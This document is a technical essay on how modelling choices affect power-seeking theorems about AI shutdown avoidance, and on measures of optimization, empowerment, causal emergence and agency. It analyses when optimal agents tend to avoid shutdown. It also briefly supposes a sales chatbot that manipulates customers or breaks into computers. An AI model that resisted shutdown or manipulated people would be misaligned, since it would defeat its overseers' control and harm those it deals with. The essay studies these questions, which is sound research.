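Permutation invariance treats every state on a list alike, but the modeller chooses which states to list. Turner and colleagues apply their theorems to shutdown on the grounds that an agent's Markov decision process often represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The results depend heavily on the number of terminal states.

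### One shutdown state or nine

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or settle into one of three permanent jobs. Its objective is to maximize its long-run average reward, and the four end states have rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4.

Now suppose the robot can switch off in any of three rooms, with its arm in any of three positions, and we list these as separate states. There are then nine off states and three on states, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/12, or 1/4. The ranking by POWER, which averages the best attainable value over reward functions, also reverses. With uniform rewards, the POWER of staying on is 3/4 under both descriptions, but that of switching off rises from 1/2 to 9/10.

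The reversal requires the nine states to have separate rewards. If the arm's position when the robot switches off doesn't affect the reward, all nine share one reward, and the probability that staying on is optimal goes back to 3/4. The robot must also be able to choose among the nine. If it lands in one of them at random, switching off is worth the average of the nine rewards instead of the highest. With uniformly distributed rewards, the probability is then 31/36, or about 86%.

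Merging states also changes the result. If we merge the three jobs into one "still running" state and keep a single shutdown state, staying on is optimal with probability 1/2.

Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown is a special case of a more general one. If the agent can reach another permanent state, then for any given permanent state, at least as many permutations of the rewards favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up there. This applies to each of the robot's jobs as well as to shutdown. With twelve end states, the robot avoids any particular way of switching off with probability 11/12, but it switches off in some way with probability 3/4.

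In their Pac-Man example, when a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game enters a "game over" state that displays the final configuration of the maze. Different deaths therefore lead to different end states, and Pac-Man can reach most of them only by surviving for a while. The theorem implies that under most reward functions it is optimal to avoid the ghost next to him, but not that it is optimal to avoid ghosts indefinitely, since many of the other end states are also deaths.

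### A log of every action

A critic of the theorems described a more systematic way to split states. If a student writes up every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the state includes the blog's contents, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The graph of states then becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point.

In a small example, an agent first chooses "off" or "on" and then makes two button presses, choosing between two buttons each time. If it chose "on", a lamp turns blue or red after each press, depending on the button. If it chose "off", the buttons do nothing and the lamp stays dark. The table shows how likely "on" is to be optimal when every outcome we distinguish has an independent value.

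| What we distinguish | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Chance that "on" is optimal | The same with ten presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final colour | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Every colour shown | 1 | 4 | 4/5 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Every button pressed | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, POWER is also the same after "off" and "on", at 4/5 with uniform rewards. In an evenly branching tree that never ends, every state has the same POWER because the futures available from each one have the same structure. If the tree ends after a fixed number of steps, all states at the same step have the same POWER, so in both cases no action leads to more POWER than another.

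Adding the log doesn't have to change the agent's goals. If we carry over the original rewards, which depend only on the final colour, "on" is still optimal with probability 2/3. But these rewards are no longer independent across the states we now distinguish, since all four histories that start with "off" have the same reward.

Counting permutations does not avoid the problem. Suppose the reward is 1 for a dark lamp and 0 for either colour. There are three ways to assign these rewards to the three final states, and two of them favour "on". With the log, four histories have a reward of 1 and four have 0, which gives 70 possible assignments. One favours "off", one favours "on", and the other 68 are ties. Most of the 70 make the reward depend on the log, although the original reward function did not.

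Alexander Turner, lead author of the power-seeking papers, accepted that the tendency disappears in the tree, but objected that the log is supernatural because it keeps recording the agent's choices after something has blown the agent up. A security camera wouldn't do this, because a destroyed robot makes no more choices. In the lamp example, a log that stops at shutdown leaves one outcome after "off" and four after "on", so "on" is more likely to be optimal than when the state records only the final colour.

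The critic answered that the world may already contain such a log. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, and different actions have different effects, we could work out the agent's past actions from a complete description of the present. This reply applies to a robot locked in a box, though not to one that has been destroyed. The boxed robot can still move its fingers, and if every arrangement of atoms is a separate state, it may have as many possible futures as a robot free to roam. Most people would say the free robot has more power because they care little about the exact position of a finger.

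A log can also undermine comparisons that don't involve counting. Survival gives more power than death under Tarsney's inclusion relation because an idle agent can get the same lottery as a dead one. Inclusion fails if outcomes also record whether the agent survived, because the two lotteries then differ. Suppose a surviving agent can idle, which leaves a lamp dark, or turn it blue or red, while death only leaves it dark. Death is never strictly better than survival if idleness and death count as the same outcome, but it is strictly best a quarter of the time if they count as different outcomes with independent utilities.

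### When goals concern whole histories

Adding a log to the state has much the same effect as letting an agent's utility depend on its whole history of actions and observations. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, pointed out that any behaviour is then optimal for some utility function. For any policy, we can give a utility of 1 to each action the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that constantly twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind.

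Utilities that depend only on the final state are more restrictive. In the lamp example, no reward for the final colour makes "on, left, right" better than "on, right, right", because both end with the same colour. If all eight button sequences instead have independent utilities, each is uniquely best with probability 1/8.

The middle row of the table shows that a longer memory doesn't always weaken the tendency to stay on. If utility depends on observations but not actions, an agent that shuts down has only one possible history, while the number of possible histories for an agent that stays on grows exponentially with time. Turner concluded that the tendency is much stronger for these goals than for goals about states, and that it disappears when utility also depends on actions. The agent and its environment are the same in all three cases.

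Turner and the critic agreed that real goals have more structure than independent draws over histories. Turner suggested a preference for simple reward functions as a first approximation. The critic thought that few simple goals would depend on a log. Turner did not find this obvious, because "begin by pressing left three times" is also a simple goal.

### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. In June 2026, he proposed using the splitting of shutdown to make agents safer. In his example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The theorems imply that most permutations of the rewards favour entering the right-hand room over shutting down.

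Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Its states correspond to harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, every pattern of visits available in either room has a counterpart there, so the same theorem now implies that optimal policies tend to enter Dreamland. For example, if Dreamland has 97 states, the rest of the world offers three permanent jobs, and rewards are independent, then entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 97%.

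Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove by telling agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are nearly the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but defenders who give it must give up the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with thousands makes little difference to the agent, we can't infer much from there being only one originally.

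The second answer is more plausible, and a defender can still offer some support for it. Suppose only 5% of possible goals distinguish between kinds of sheep-counting, while all of them distinguish between the three jobs. Staying out of Dreamland is then optimal with probability 0.95 × 3/4 + 0.05 × 3/100, or about 71%. This restores most of the original tendency, but it relies on a premise about what agents are likely to care about. The premise may well be true, since people mostly build agents to affect the world outside them. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a substantive assumption of this kind.

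### The agent's encodings fix the states

Turner had already answered the claim that anyone can split states at will, which he once accepted himself. The example discussed was an end state that might be "a million different states" that look alike to us. If so, most reward functions would favour going there, and the theorems would depend on subjective modelling choices.

His reply starts from a trained agent's policy, a function that takes in an observation and returns an action, or probabilities for several actions. The agent's designers must decide how to encode observations and actions. The observations might be camera images or Pac-Man screens, and the actions might be the numbers 1 to 10, which a computer sends to motors or to the game. These encodings define an interface between the agent and the world.

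Suppose that what the agent observes next depends only on its current observation and its latest action. The observations are then the states, the encoded actions are the actions, and the task determines the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Nothing in the MDP is left to choose. (Turner sets aside events such as a gamma ray hitting the computer.)

The claim that Pac-Man's death consists of 5 googolplex states is therefore a claim about the encoding, and we can check the encoding and find that it is false. The claim also implies that a programmer could write a reward function that distinguishes all these death states. Turner says that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

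Computer chess offers some support for relying on the given states. Beal and Smith studied a chess program that assigned random values to positions, and found that it played better when it searched further ahead. The highest of many random values tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the search favoured moves that left the program more options, which is an advantage in real chess. The rules of chess determine which positions are different, and with states defined that way, even random goals favoured something useful.

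One reader objected that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the interface. A designer could encode Pac-Man's future as a single state called "live happily ever after", and the tendency to avoid the ghost would disappear. Turner replied that the interface of an actual agent is an empirical matter. Different designs can produce different MDPs, but the person predicting an agent's behaviour doesn't choose the design.

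### How far the reply reaches

This is a good answer for an existing agent whose encodings we can inspect. A critic can't change the prediction by renaming or splitting states that the agent receives as the same input. But the reply doesn't answer Thorstad, because he proposes to build a different agent. A developer could feed a switched-off robot a stream of numbered sheep, which would make the states of Dreamland as real as any others.

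Predictions about future agents are harder because we have to guess their encodings. Suppose we think a future robot has a 60% chance of having one shutdown state and a 40% chance of having nine, with three jobs and independent rewards in both cases. The probability that staying on is optimal is then 0.6 × 3/4 + 0.4 × 1/4, or 55%. Turner says that no subjective freedom remains in the prediction once we include our beliefs about the design and about the rewards that go with each design. That is true of the calculation, but people can reasonably disagree about the 60% estimate. Turner also thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, though he did not claim to have shown this.

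Many agents also don't observe everything relevant. Two corridors can look the same to a robot's camera, so its current image doesn't determine what it will see next. Turner thought his point would carry over to such cases. But a standard way to recover an MDP is to include past observations and actions in the state, and the states then form a tree again.

This is normal for language models, since a chatbot's input usually includes everything it has written in the conversation so far, and so contains an action log. The critic described a sales chatbot whose state is the text of the conversation, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. Turner agreed that POWER is the same in every state of this MDP and that most goals over its states favour no particular kind of message.

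The critic was more worried about a chatbot whose goal is to get the customer to pay as much as possible, and which might therefore manipulate the customer or break into computers. Turner replied that this concerns one reward function, while his results are about most of them. He is right about the theorems, but for the same reason an even count over the encoded states gives no reassurance about an agent with that goal. The goal may also depend on facts that the encoded states leave out, since two conversations with the same text can end with different payments.

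Trained agents may have goals that their designers never specified. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals represented in its own model of the environment. That model may omit differences between camera images or distinguish situations that produce the same image. The interface determines what information reaches the agent, but not which differences the agent cares about. In 2023, Turner wrote that the technical claims in an extension of his theorems were correct, but that the extension was practically irrelevant to alignment because it treated reward functions as goals and assumed optimal policies.

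### Rewards that depend on features

In later work, Turner stopped giving each state its own reward. In a world with a trillion states, nobody could specify an independent reward for each one. Practical reward functions depend on features such as points scored or dots eaten, and states with the same features get the same reward.

In his example, an agent can go left to two end states, both marked with a triangle, or right to three, two marked with a circle and one with a star. With independent rewards for the five states, going right is optimal with probability 3/5. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three independent rewards, two of them on the right, so the probability is 2/3.

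This handles idle splitting well. Nine shutdown states with the same features count as one, and a blog that no feature depends on is ignored, as are the differences between imaginary sheep. But someone must choose the features. Suppose the two triangles are red and blue, and everything on the right is green. If the reward depends on colour instead of shape, two of the three rewards are on the left, and going right is optimal with probability only 1/3.

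Features can also remove the symmetry that the theorems require. Suppose going left leads to a permanent state with coordinates (−1, −1), going right leads to one at (1, 1), and the reward is ax + by. Going right is optimal when a + b is positive. Swapping a and b does not change their sum, so no permutation of the weights turns an agent that goes left into one that goes right, and the theorem does not apply. The signs of the weights matter similarly when the features are resources, because an agent whose weights are all negative does best by throwing its resources away.

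### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli's theorems about retargetable procedures, which need not be optimal, also quantify how strong a tendency is. If each setting that favours outcome set A over B has n permuted versions that favour B over A, and no two of these are the same, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The permuted settings must also be permitted. For example, if a developer always values keys above swords, a proof that relies on swapping the two values doesn't apply.

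They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items such as keys and swords. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is going down a ladder. If an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, four times as many permutations of the rewards favour one of the other four actions as favour going down the ladder.

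Suppose that every first action except going down leads to death. If we instead define the rewards over the game screen at step 1,000, most permutations favour going down, because it leads to far more possible screens. The two lists of outcomes therefore lead to opposite predictions about the same first move. Turner and Tadepalli consider final outcomes more relevant, because a training method that can redirect only an agent's immediate actions is less useful and seems less worrying.

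Even a procedure that ignores rewards depends on the list of states. Turner and Tadepalli's random agent picks a final screen at random and then plays to reach it. They compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. In the robot example, picking an end state at random leads to shutdown with probability 1/4 if the list has one shutdown state and 3/4 if it has nine.

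The training method's ability also matters. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing video games, never learned to leave the first room, so no permutation of the item values could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later method, explores much more of the game, and Turner and Tadepalli expect its behaviour to change much more readily with the rewards.

Retargetability does have one advantage over POWER. It compares the probabilities of two sets of outcomes, and the probability that a trained agent leaves the room doesn't depend on how finely we divide the ways of leaving. But the number of settings that make the agent leave still depends on how finely the reward function divides the items. Suppose an agent can carry one item and takes whichever is worth more, a key in the first room or a sword outside. If the two have different values, half of the permutations of those values make it leave.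 If the reward function instead has a separate weight for each of three colours of key, all available in the first room, only a quarter do.

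## Coarse-graining in optimizing systems and in measures of control

The power-seeking theorems depend on the list of states because they attach a reward to each one. Some definitions of optimization and control use no rewards but still depend on how finely we divide the states. AI alignment researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad "basin of attraction" to a smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed. One of his examples is a sealed chamber containing builders, food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it, and the chamber still ends up containing the house.

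The definition doesn't require us to identify an agent or its preferences, so a growing tree and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualify. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't, because if we move one of them, they come to rest in a different arrangement.

Whether a system counts as an optimizing system depends on what we record about it. If we record only whether the billiard balls have stopped, every starting state leads to the same end state, so the table counts. The ball in the valley no longer counts if we record every atom, because each push leaves a different pattern of vibrations in the ground.

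### Exact states do not converge

In classical physics, an exact state, or microstate, gives the position and momentum of every particle. A set of microstates has a volume, just as a set of points on a map has an area. Liouville's theorem says that this volume stays constant as a closed system evolves. For one particle with position q, momentum p and energy H(q, p), Hamilton's equations give the rates of change as ∂H/∂p for q and −∂H/∂p's counterpart, −∂H/∂q, for p. The rate at which a small region of states expands is therefore

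∂/∂q (∂H/∂p) − ∂/∂p (∂H/∂q) = 0.

A region of states can stretch in one direction only by shrinking in another, as *Liouville's Theorem and the Second Law* shows for a small rectangle.

Suppose that every microstate in a basin B ends up in a target set T. The final microstates take up as much volume as B did, so T is at least as large as B. If T lies inside B and B has a finite volume, T and B have the same volume. Flint asks us to analyse closed systems that contain everything involved, and the exact description of such a system never shows any narrowing.

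A toy example shows where the narrowing comes from. A ball can be in any of four places, and the ground has four internal states. If the ball starts in place i and the ground in state 1, the ball ends in place 1 and the ground in state i. There are four possible joint states before and four after, but if we record only the ball's place, four possibilities become one. This works because the ground started in a known state. If it could start in any of its four states, there would be 16 possible starts, and at most four of them could end with the ball in place 1.

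*The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* uses a similar toy system to show that Liouville's theorem forbids four joint states from all turning into the same one. Ordinary objects only seem to merge states in this way. *Liouville's theorem and the foundation of classical mechanics* (2019) explains that when two blocks slide across a table at different speeds and both stop, they appear to reach the same state because nobody can track the atoms in the blocks and the table.

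The same theorem implies that entropy, as J. Willard Gibbs defined it, stays constant in an isolated system, although the second law of thermodynamics leads us to expect it to rise. According to *Convergence, and lack of convergence, of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium* (2024), Gibbs proposed coarse-graining as the solution. Merging microstates into cells also allows a system to narrow in Flint's sense, but only if we count the cells equally. Suppose a ball can start in any of four cells, each containing 10 microstates, and always ends in a single cell where the ground is warm, which contains 1,000. The target is a quarter of the size of the basin if we count cells, but 25 times as large if we count microstates.

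Whether a set of states shrinks depends on how its size is measured. If a process halves an object's distance from a wall, starting distances between 1 and 16 metres become distances between 0.5 and 8 metres. The range shrinks from 15 metres to 7.5, but on a logarithmic scale it spans four doublings both before and after. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that "smaller" makes little sense for infinite spaces, since a neighbourhood of a square root can be the same size as the set of all positive numbers. Under Liouville volume, the natural choice in physics, no set of states shrinks.

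### Narrowing in one part of the world

In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C accepts the volume argument and concludes that an agent can reduce the entropy of only part of the world. Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to specify a state. An agent can reduce it in one part by releasing heat elsewhere or by recording the part's state in its own memory. It can also use information it already has. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the agent's memory contains a copy of the switch's position. If the agent turns the switch off whenever the copy reads "on", the entropy of the switch falls from 1 bit to 0. The memory still has 1 bit of entropy, so the total for the switch and memory together remains 1 bit.

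I think this answer rescues the definition, and it fits Flint's shorter version, in which "some part of the universe" moves towards the target. But someone must choose the part, and Flint had hoped to avoid separating the thing being optimized from the thing doing the optimizing. Flint also suggests allowing an outside power source or setting a time limit, because any sealed chamber eventually runs out of usable energy. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

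Restricting the definition to physical parts does block one trick. A reader pointed out that we can add imaginary variables to any system and have them reset to zero at each step. Ten such binary variables make the basin 1,024 times as large without enlarging the target. Resetting ten real switches would move their entropy elsewhere, so we could no longer enlarge the basin without a physical effect. We would still have to decide whether the switches belong to the part we are measuring.

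Daniel C's account also limits how we can merge microstates. It uses Markovian coarse-grainings, in which the probabilities of the next cell depend only on the current one. This condition rules out many groupings, but it doesn't determine how fine the grouping should be, because both extremes satisfy it. Exact states satisfy it because each determines the next, and a single cell containing everything satisfies it trivially.

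### Empowerment and the agent's sensors

A measure of control can take its grain from the agent's own sensors. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actions to its later observations through the environment. If A is the action, O the observation and H the entropy, the mutual information is

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A),

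where H(O | A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; O) over all ways of choosing actions at random. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

If four actions lead to four distinguishable cells, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the agent's sensor merges the cells in pairs, empowerment falls to 1 bit. Merging three of the cells also gives 1 bit, because the agent can make the two sensor readings equally likely by choosing the fourth action half the time.

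Merging observations can never raise empowerment. Let O′ be the merged version of O. We can split the information that the two together carry about the action in either order:

I(A; O) + I(A; O′ | O) = I(A; O′) + I(A; O | O′).

The second term is zero because O determines O′, and the last term can't be negative. So I(A; O′) ≤ I(A; O) for any way of choosing actions, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Because this includes the way of choosing actions that maximizes I(A; O′), the maximum of I(A; O) is at least as large as the maximum of I(A; O′).

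Splitting an observation by independent noise does not change empowerment. If a coin toss determines whether each of the four cells looks red or blue, there are eight observations and H(O) rises from 2 bits to 3, but H(O | A) also rises, from 0 bits to 1, so empowerment is still 2 bits. Listing the same action twice does not change empowerment either, although it does change the measure of goal-directedness in the mouse example. Empowerment is more robust than a count of outcomes in both respects.

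Rankings can still reverse when observations merge. Suppose an agent can reach four cells from one room and three from another. The first room gives 2 bits and the second 1.58. If the sensor groups the first room's four cells into two pairs and gives only one reading for each pair, that room gives only 1 bit and ranks below the second.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a grid world with a box that the agent can push. If the agent senses only its own position, every square has the same empowerment. If it also senses the box, squares near the box have more, because routes that end on the same square can leave the box in different places. The agent's actions have the same effects on the world in both cases.

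Klyubin and colleagues would say that the measure should behave this way, since it concerns what the agent can do and perceive, which they distinguish from what an all-knowing observer would detect. That is a good reason not to let the modeller choose the cells. This reasoning resembles Turner's argument that an agent's encodings determine its states, and it works best for an agent with known sensors.

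Merging starting states can also lower empowerment. Suppose a lamp's switch is wired backwards half the time. Empowerment is 1 bit if we calculate it separately for each wiring. If we merge the two cases, pressing "up" and pressing "down" each turn the lamp on half the time, so empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, resolving more of the starting state never lowers average empowerment.

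### Too much detail and too little noise

An action log, which can give every state the same POWER, also gives every state the maximum empowerment if the agent can sense the log. Salge and colleagues report that in a maze with five actions, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. With an action log, all 3,125 action sequences would count separately, so every square would have 11.6 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent with unlimited perception has no reason to prefer one place to another. The same is true of an agent that can reach every square from every other.

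A noiseless sensor that reads exact real numbers could receive unlimited information, so empowerment could be infinite. Rounding the readings avoids this, but it can create false differences in empowerment between positions. In Salge and colleagues' example, an agent on a uniform line moves 0.2 left or right at a time, and the model rounds its position to the nearest integer. From 1.5, the two moves lead to different integers, so empowerment is 1 bit. From 1.0, both moves round to 1, so empowerment is zero. Because the line is uniform, this difference is an artifact of the model's rounding, unless the agent's sensor really does round.

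Adding noise avoids sharp boundaries, but the result then depends on the amount of noise. For a simple channel with normally distributed noise, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the signal power and N is the noise power. If P is 15, capacity is 2 bits when N is 1 and 1 bit when N is 5. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) takes as explicit inputs one matrix that selects which parts of the future state count and another that describes the sensor noise. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which measures empowerment per joule, also lists a "resolution convention" among its inputs.

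Other recent work uses empowerment to describe agency in AI systems. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment really responds, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs. Someone who adjusts a disconnected office thermostat may have 1 bit of subjective empowerment but no objective empowerment. The paper also notes that pursuing an objective reduces an agent's empowerment by limiting the action distributions available to it. Klyubin and colleagues instead ignore the agent's actual behaviour and ask what its body could do. A robot with four effective actions and a program that always picks the same one therefore has 2 bits of empowerment if we ignore the program, and none if we include it.

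*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the idea to a human who shares an environment with a robot. It counts the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one, and lets the human respond to what happens along the way. The maximum over T steps is T times the logarithm of the number of actions. On an open grid with five actions, an agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives 5.9 bits for the final position. The whole sequence of positions reveals every move, so it gives 11.6 bits, the same as an action log. Near walls the sequence reveals less, because bumping into a wall looks the same as standing still.

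### Effective information can rise when states merge

Effective information measures how much a system's present state determines its next one. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) calculates it by setting the system to each of its n states with probability 1/n and taking the mutual information between that state and the next. When merging states increases effective information, Hoel calls this causal emergence and argues that the coarser description captures the system's causal structure better.

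In the four-state example, each of the first three states leads to one of those three at random, and the fourth always leads to itself. With uniform interventions, all four next states are equally likely, so their entropy is 2 bits. Knowing the present state reduces this entropy to 3/4 × log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits, so effective information is 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states, each of the two resulting states always leads to itself, and effective information rises to 1 bit.

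This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the interventions changed along with the description. Merging raised the fourth state's probability from 1/4 to 1/2.

| Probability of setting the fourth state | Information with four states | Information after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If x is the probability of setting the fourth state, the mutual information is −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) in both descriptions, because the next state reveals only whether the system started in the fourth state. The mutual information is highest at x = 1/2, so the channel capacity is 1 bit before and after merging. Hoel compares the top left of the table with the bottom right.

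Splitting the random group into more states makes the apparent gain from merging larger. With 99 random states and one fixed state, effective information is 0.08 bits, but merging the 99 still gives 1 bit. Merging can also lower effective information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives a network of on-off elements with an effective information of 1.15 bits. One way of merging its states raises this to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18.

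Hoel compares a coarser description to a code for a noisy channel. Sending four messages through the four-state system loses 1.19 of the 2 bits, while sending only two, "first three" and "fourth", loses nothing. The code lets an engineer use the channel's capacity but doesn't increase it. This seems to me the best argument for merging the states, and it doesn't require the merged system to have any causal power that the original lacked.

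### Objections to causal emergence

Critics object mainly to the uniform interventions. Hoel (2016) replies that nature may also drive a system with a regular distribution of inputs, and that some of these distributions correspond to coarser descriptions. The distribution would then be an empirical question, but nature might not drive the merged states equally often. Hoel (2025) adds in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that if the distribution couldn't differ between scales, we would have to weight the states of a light switch by the atoms in it. This is a good objection to counting atoms, but it doesn't justify equal weights for "on" and "off". If we instead choose the best distribution for each description, we get channel capacity, which merging states can't increase.

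In Hoel's newer theory, coarse-graining can raise the score even when the intervention probabilities stay the same. One version of the score divides the mutual information by log₂ n, the most that n states could carry. If we keep the original probabilities in the four-state example, the mutual information is 0.81 bits in both descriptions, but the score rises from 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 to 0.81/1 = 0.81. The new measure also detects gains from coarse-graining that the old one missed. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to a member of its own group. Merging each group into a single state leaves effective information at 1 bit but raises the new score from 1/3 to 1.

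The gain now comes from the smaller divisor, which makes the score sensitive to irrelevant detail. If a coin toss splits each state of the four-state system in two, the information stays at 0.81 bits, but the larger divisor lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.27. Hoel's other version, which doesn't use the logarithm, combines how reliably causes produce their effects with how rarely those effects occur without them. This score rises from 0.33 to 1 when the first three states merge, but adding the coin toss to the four-state system lowers it from 0.33 to 0.14.

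Another objection is that causal emergence is impossible if each exact state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. Effective information is then already at its maximum of log₂ n for n states, and a description with fewer states has a lower maximum. Classical physics is reversible in this way, so for a closed system any gain would have to come from details that the finer description already leaves out, as the narrowing does in Flint's definition. Hoel considers whether physics meets this condition at the smallest scale an open question. He also replies that the theory is still useful for systems with noise at the finest level we can observe, and that if a causal model covered the entire universe, nobody would be outside the universe to intervene on it.

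Requiring a coarser description's dynamics to be consistent with those of the underlying states narrows the choice of grain, and Hoel discards mergers that fail this requirement. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the selection of a coarse-graining as part of the theory, and requires merged states to reproduce the dynamics and to be able to substitute for the states they summarize. Hoel's theory still follows only one chosen path of successive mergers at a time, and combining the results of different paths remains an open problem.

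Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also look for agency at a coarse-grained level, but they argue that accounts like Hoel's have no cause at that level that we could change independently. In the four-state example, we can set the merged state only by setting one of the three states in it. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) makes this explicit by defining setting a merged state as a uniform choice among the states in it.

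Ohmura and colleagues propose a system in which the coarser level has laws of its own. These laws select a relation between coarse quantities, and feedback then adjusts the parts until the relation holds. Ohmura and colleagues argue that the parts don't determine the sequence of selections, so a change in the sequence can come first and cause changes in the parts. This makes it clearer what the higher-level cause would be. But in a physical machine, something has to store the current selection. If we count that component among the parts, a complete description of the parts also determines the selection. Whether the selection is independent of the parts therefore depends on where we draw the line between the parts and the controller.

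## Whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues argue that any judgement about agency requires drawing a line between a system and its surroundings and making three further choices. They take a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors proposed in 2009 and divide it into four properties, all of which an agent must have. An agent is an individual separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them.

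The argument is that checking for each of the four properties requires first making a choice, and that the four choices together make up a reference frame.

| Property | What someone must choose first | The choice for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | Does the sensor belong to the thermostat? |
| Source of action | A set of causal variables | Does the model include the thermostat's design? |
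| Goals | A test for meaningful goals | Is "always heat" a goal? |
| Adaptivity | A standard for meaningful change | Is switching from "heat" to "off" a change of behaviour? |

### Where the thermostat ends

Suppose a room is at 18 or 20 degrees equally often, and a thermostat earns a reward of 1 for heating at 18 or staying off at 20. Its sensor is faulty and always reads 19, and its controller always heats, so it earns 1/2 on average. If the sensor counts as part of the surroundings, the thermostat is optimal, because every controller would get the same reading and none could do better. If the sensor counts as part of the thermostat, the thermostat is far from optimal, because a better one would earn 1 every time.

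*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. A program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before choosing an action, and we can treat the shrinking as part of either the program or the game. The optimal policy can depend on this choice, but the expected reward of a given policy doesn't, just as the thermostat earns 1/2 whichever side of the boundary we put the sensor on.

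Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case, because it determines which system we are asking about. This makes the boundary a weak step in the argument. Two boundaries can give different answers simply because they define two different systems, just as a suitcase weighs more with its contents than without them.

### Which variables the model includes

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of agent and environment in reinforcement learning are symmetric, so swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The definitions therefore don't determine which of the two is the source of the action. By these definitions, a heated room is an agent that observes the heater's setting and outputs a temperature.

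Abel and colleagues therefore turn to causal models. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left is an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

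To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism that specifies how it depends on its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. The mouse's choice is a decision because its mechanism responds to changes in where the cheese tends to be, and stops responding if the choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up. Getting the cheese is the goal, rather than a means to something else, because the mouse responds to it even when getting the cheese has no further effects.

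If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the installed thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. It hasn't adapted to the change, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that for most policies trained by reinforcement learning, the finished policy isn't an agent but the training process is.

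The labels also depend on which variables the model includes. In another of their examples, a designer's blueprint for a thermometer determines how the thermometer is built, and so whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

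The labels change from row to row, but every row contains an agent. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that one plausible set of variables can show that there is an agent and another can show that there is none. Kenton and colleagues say only that the level of detail may affect whether their method discovers agents. We can hide the designer by leaving out everything the blueprint affects, but failing to detect an agent does not show that there isn't one.

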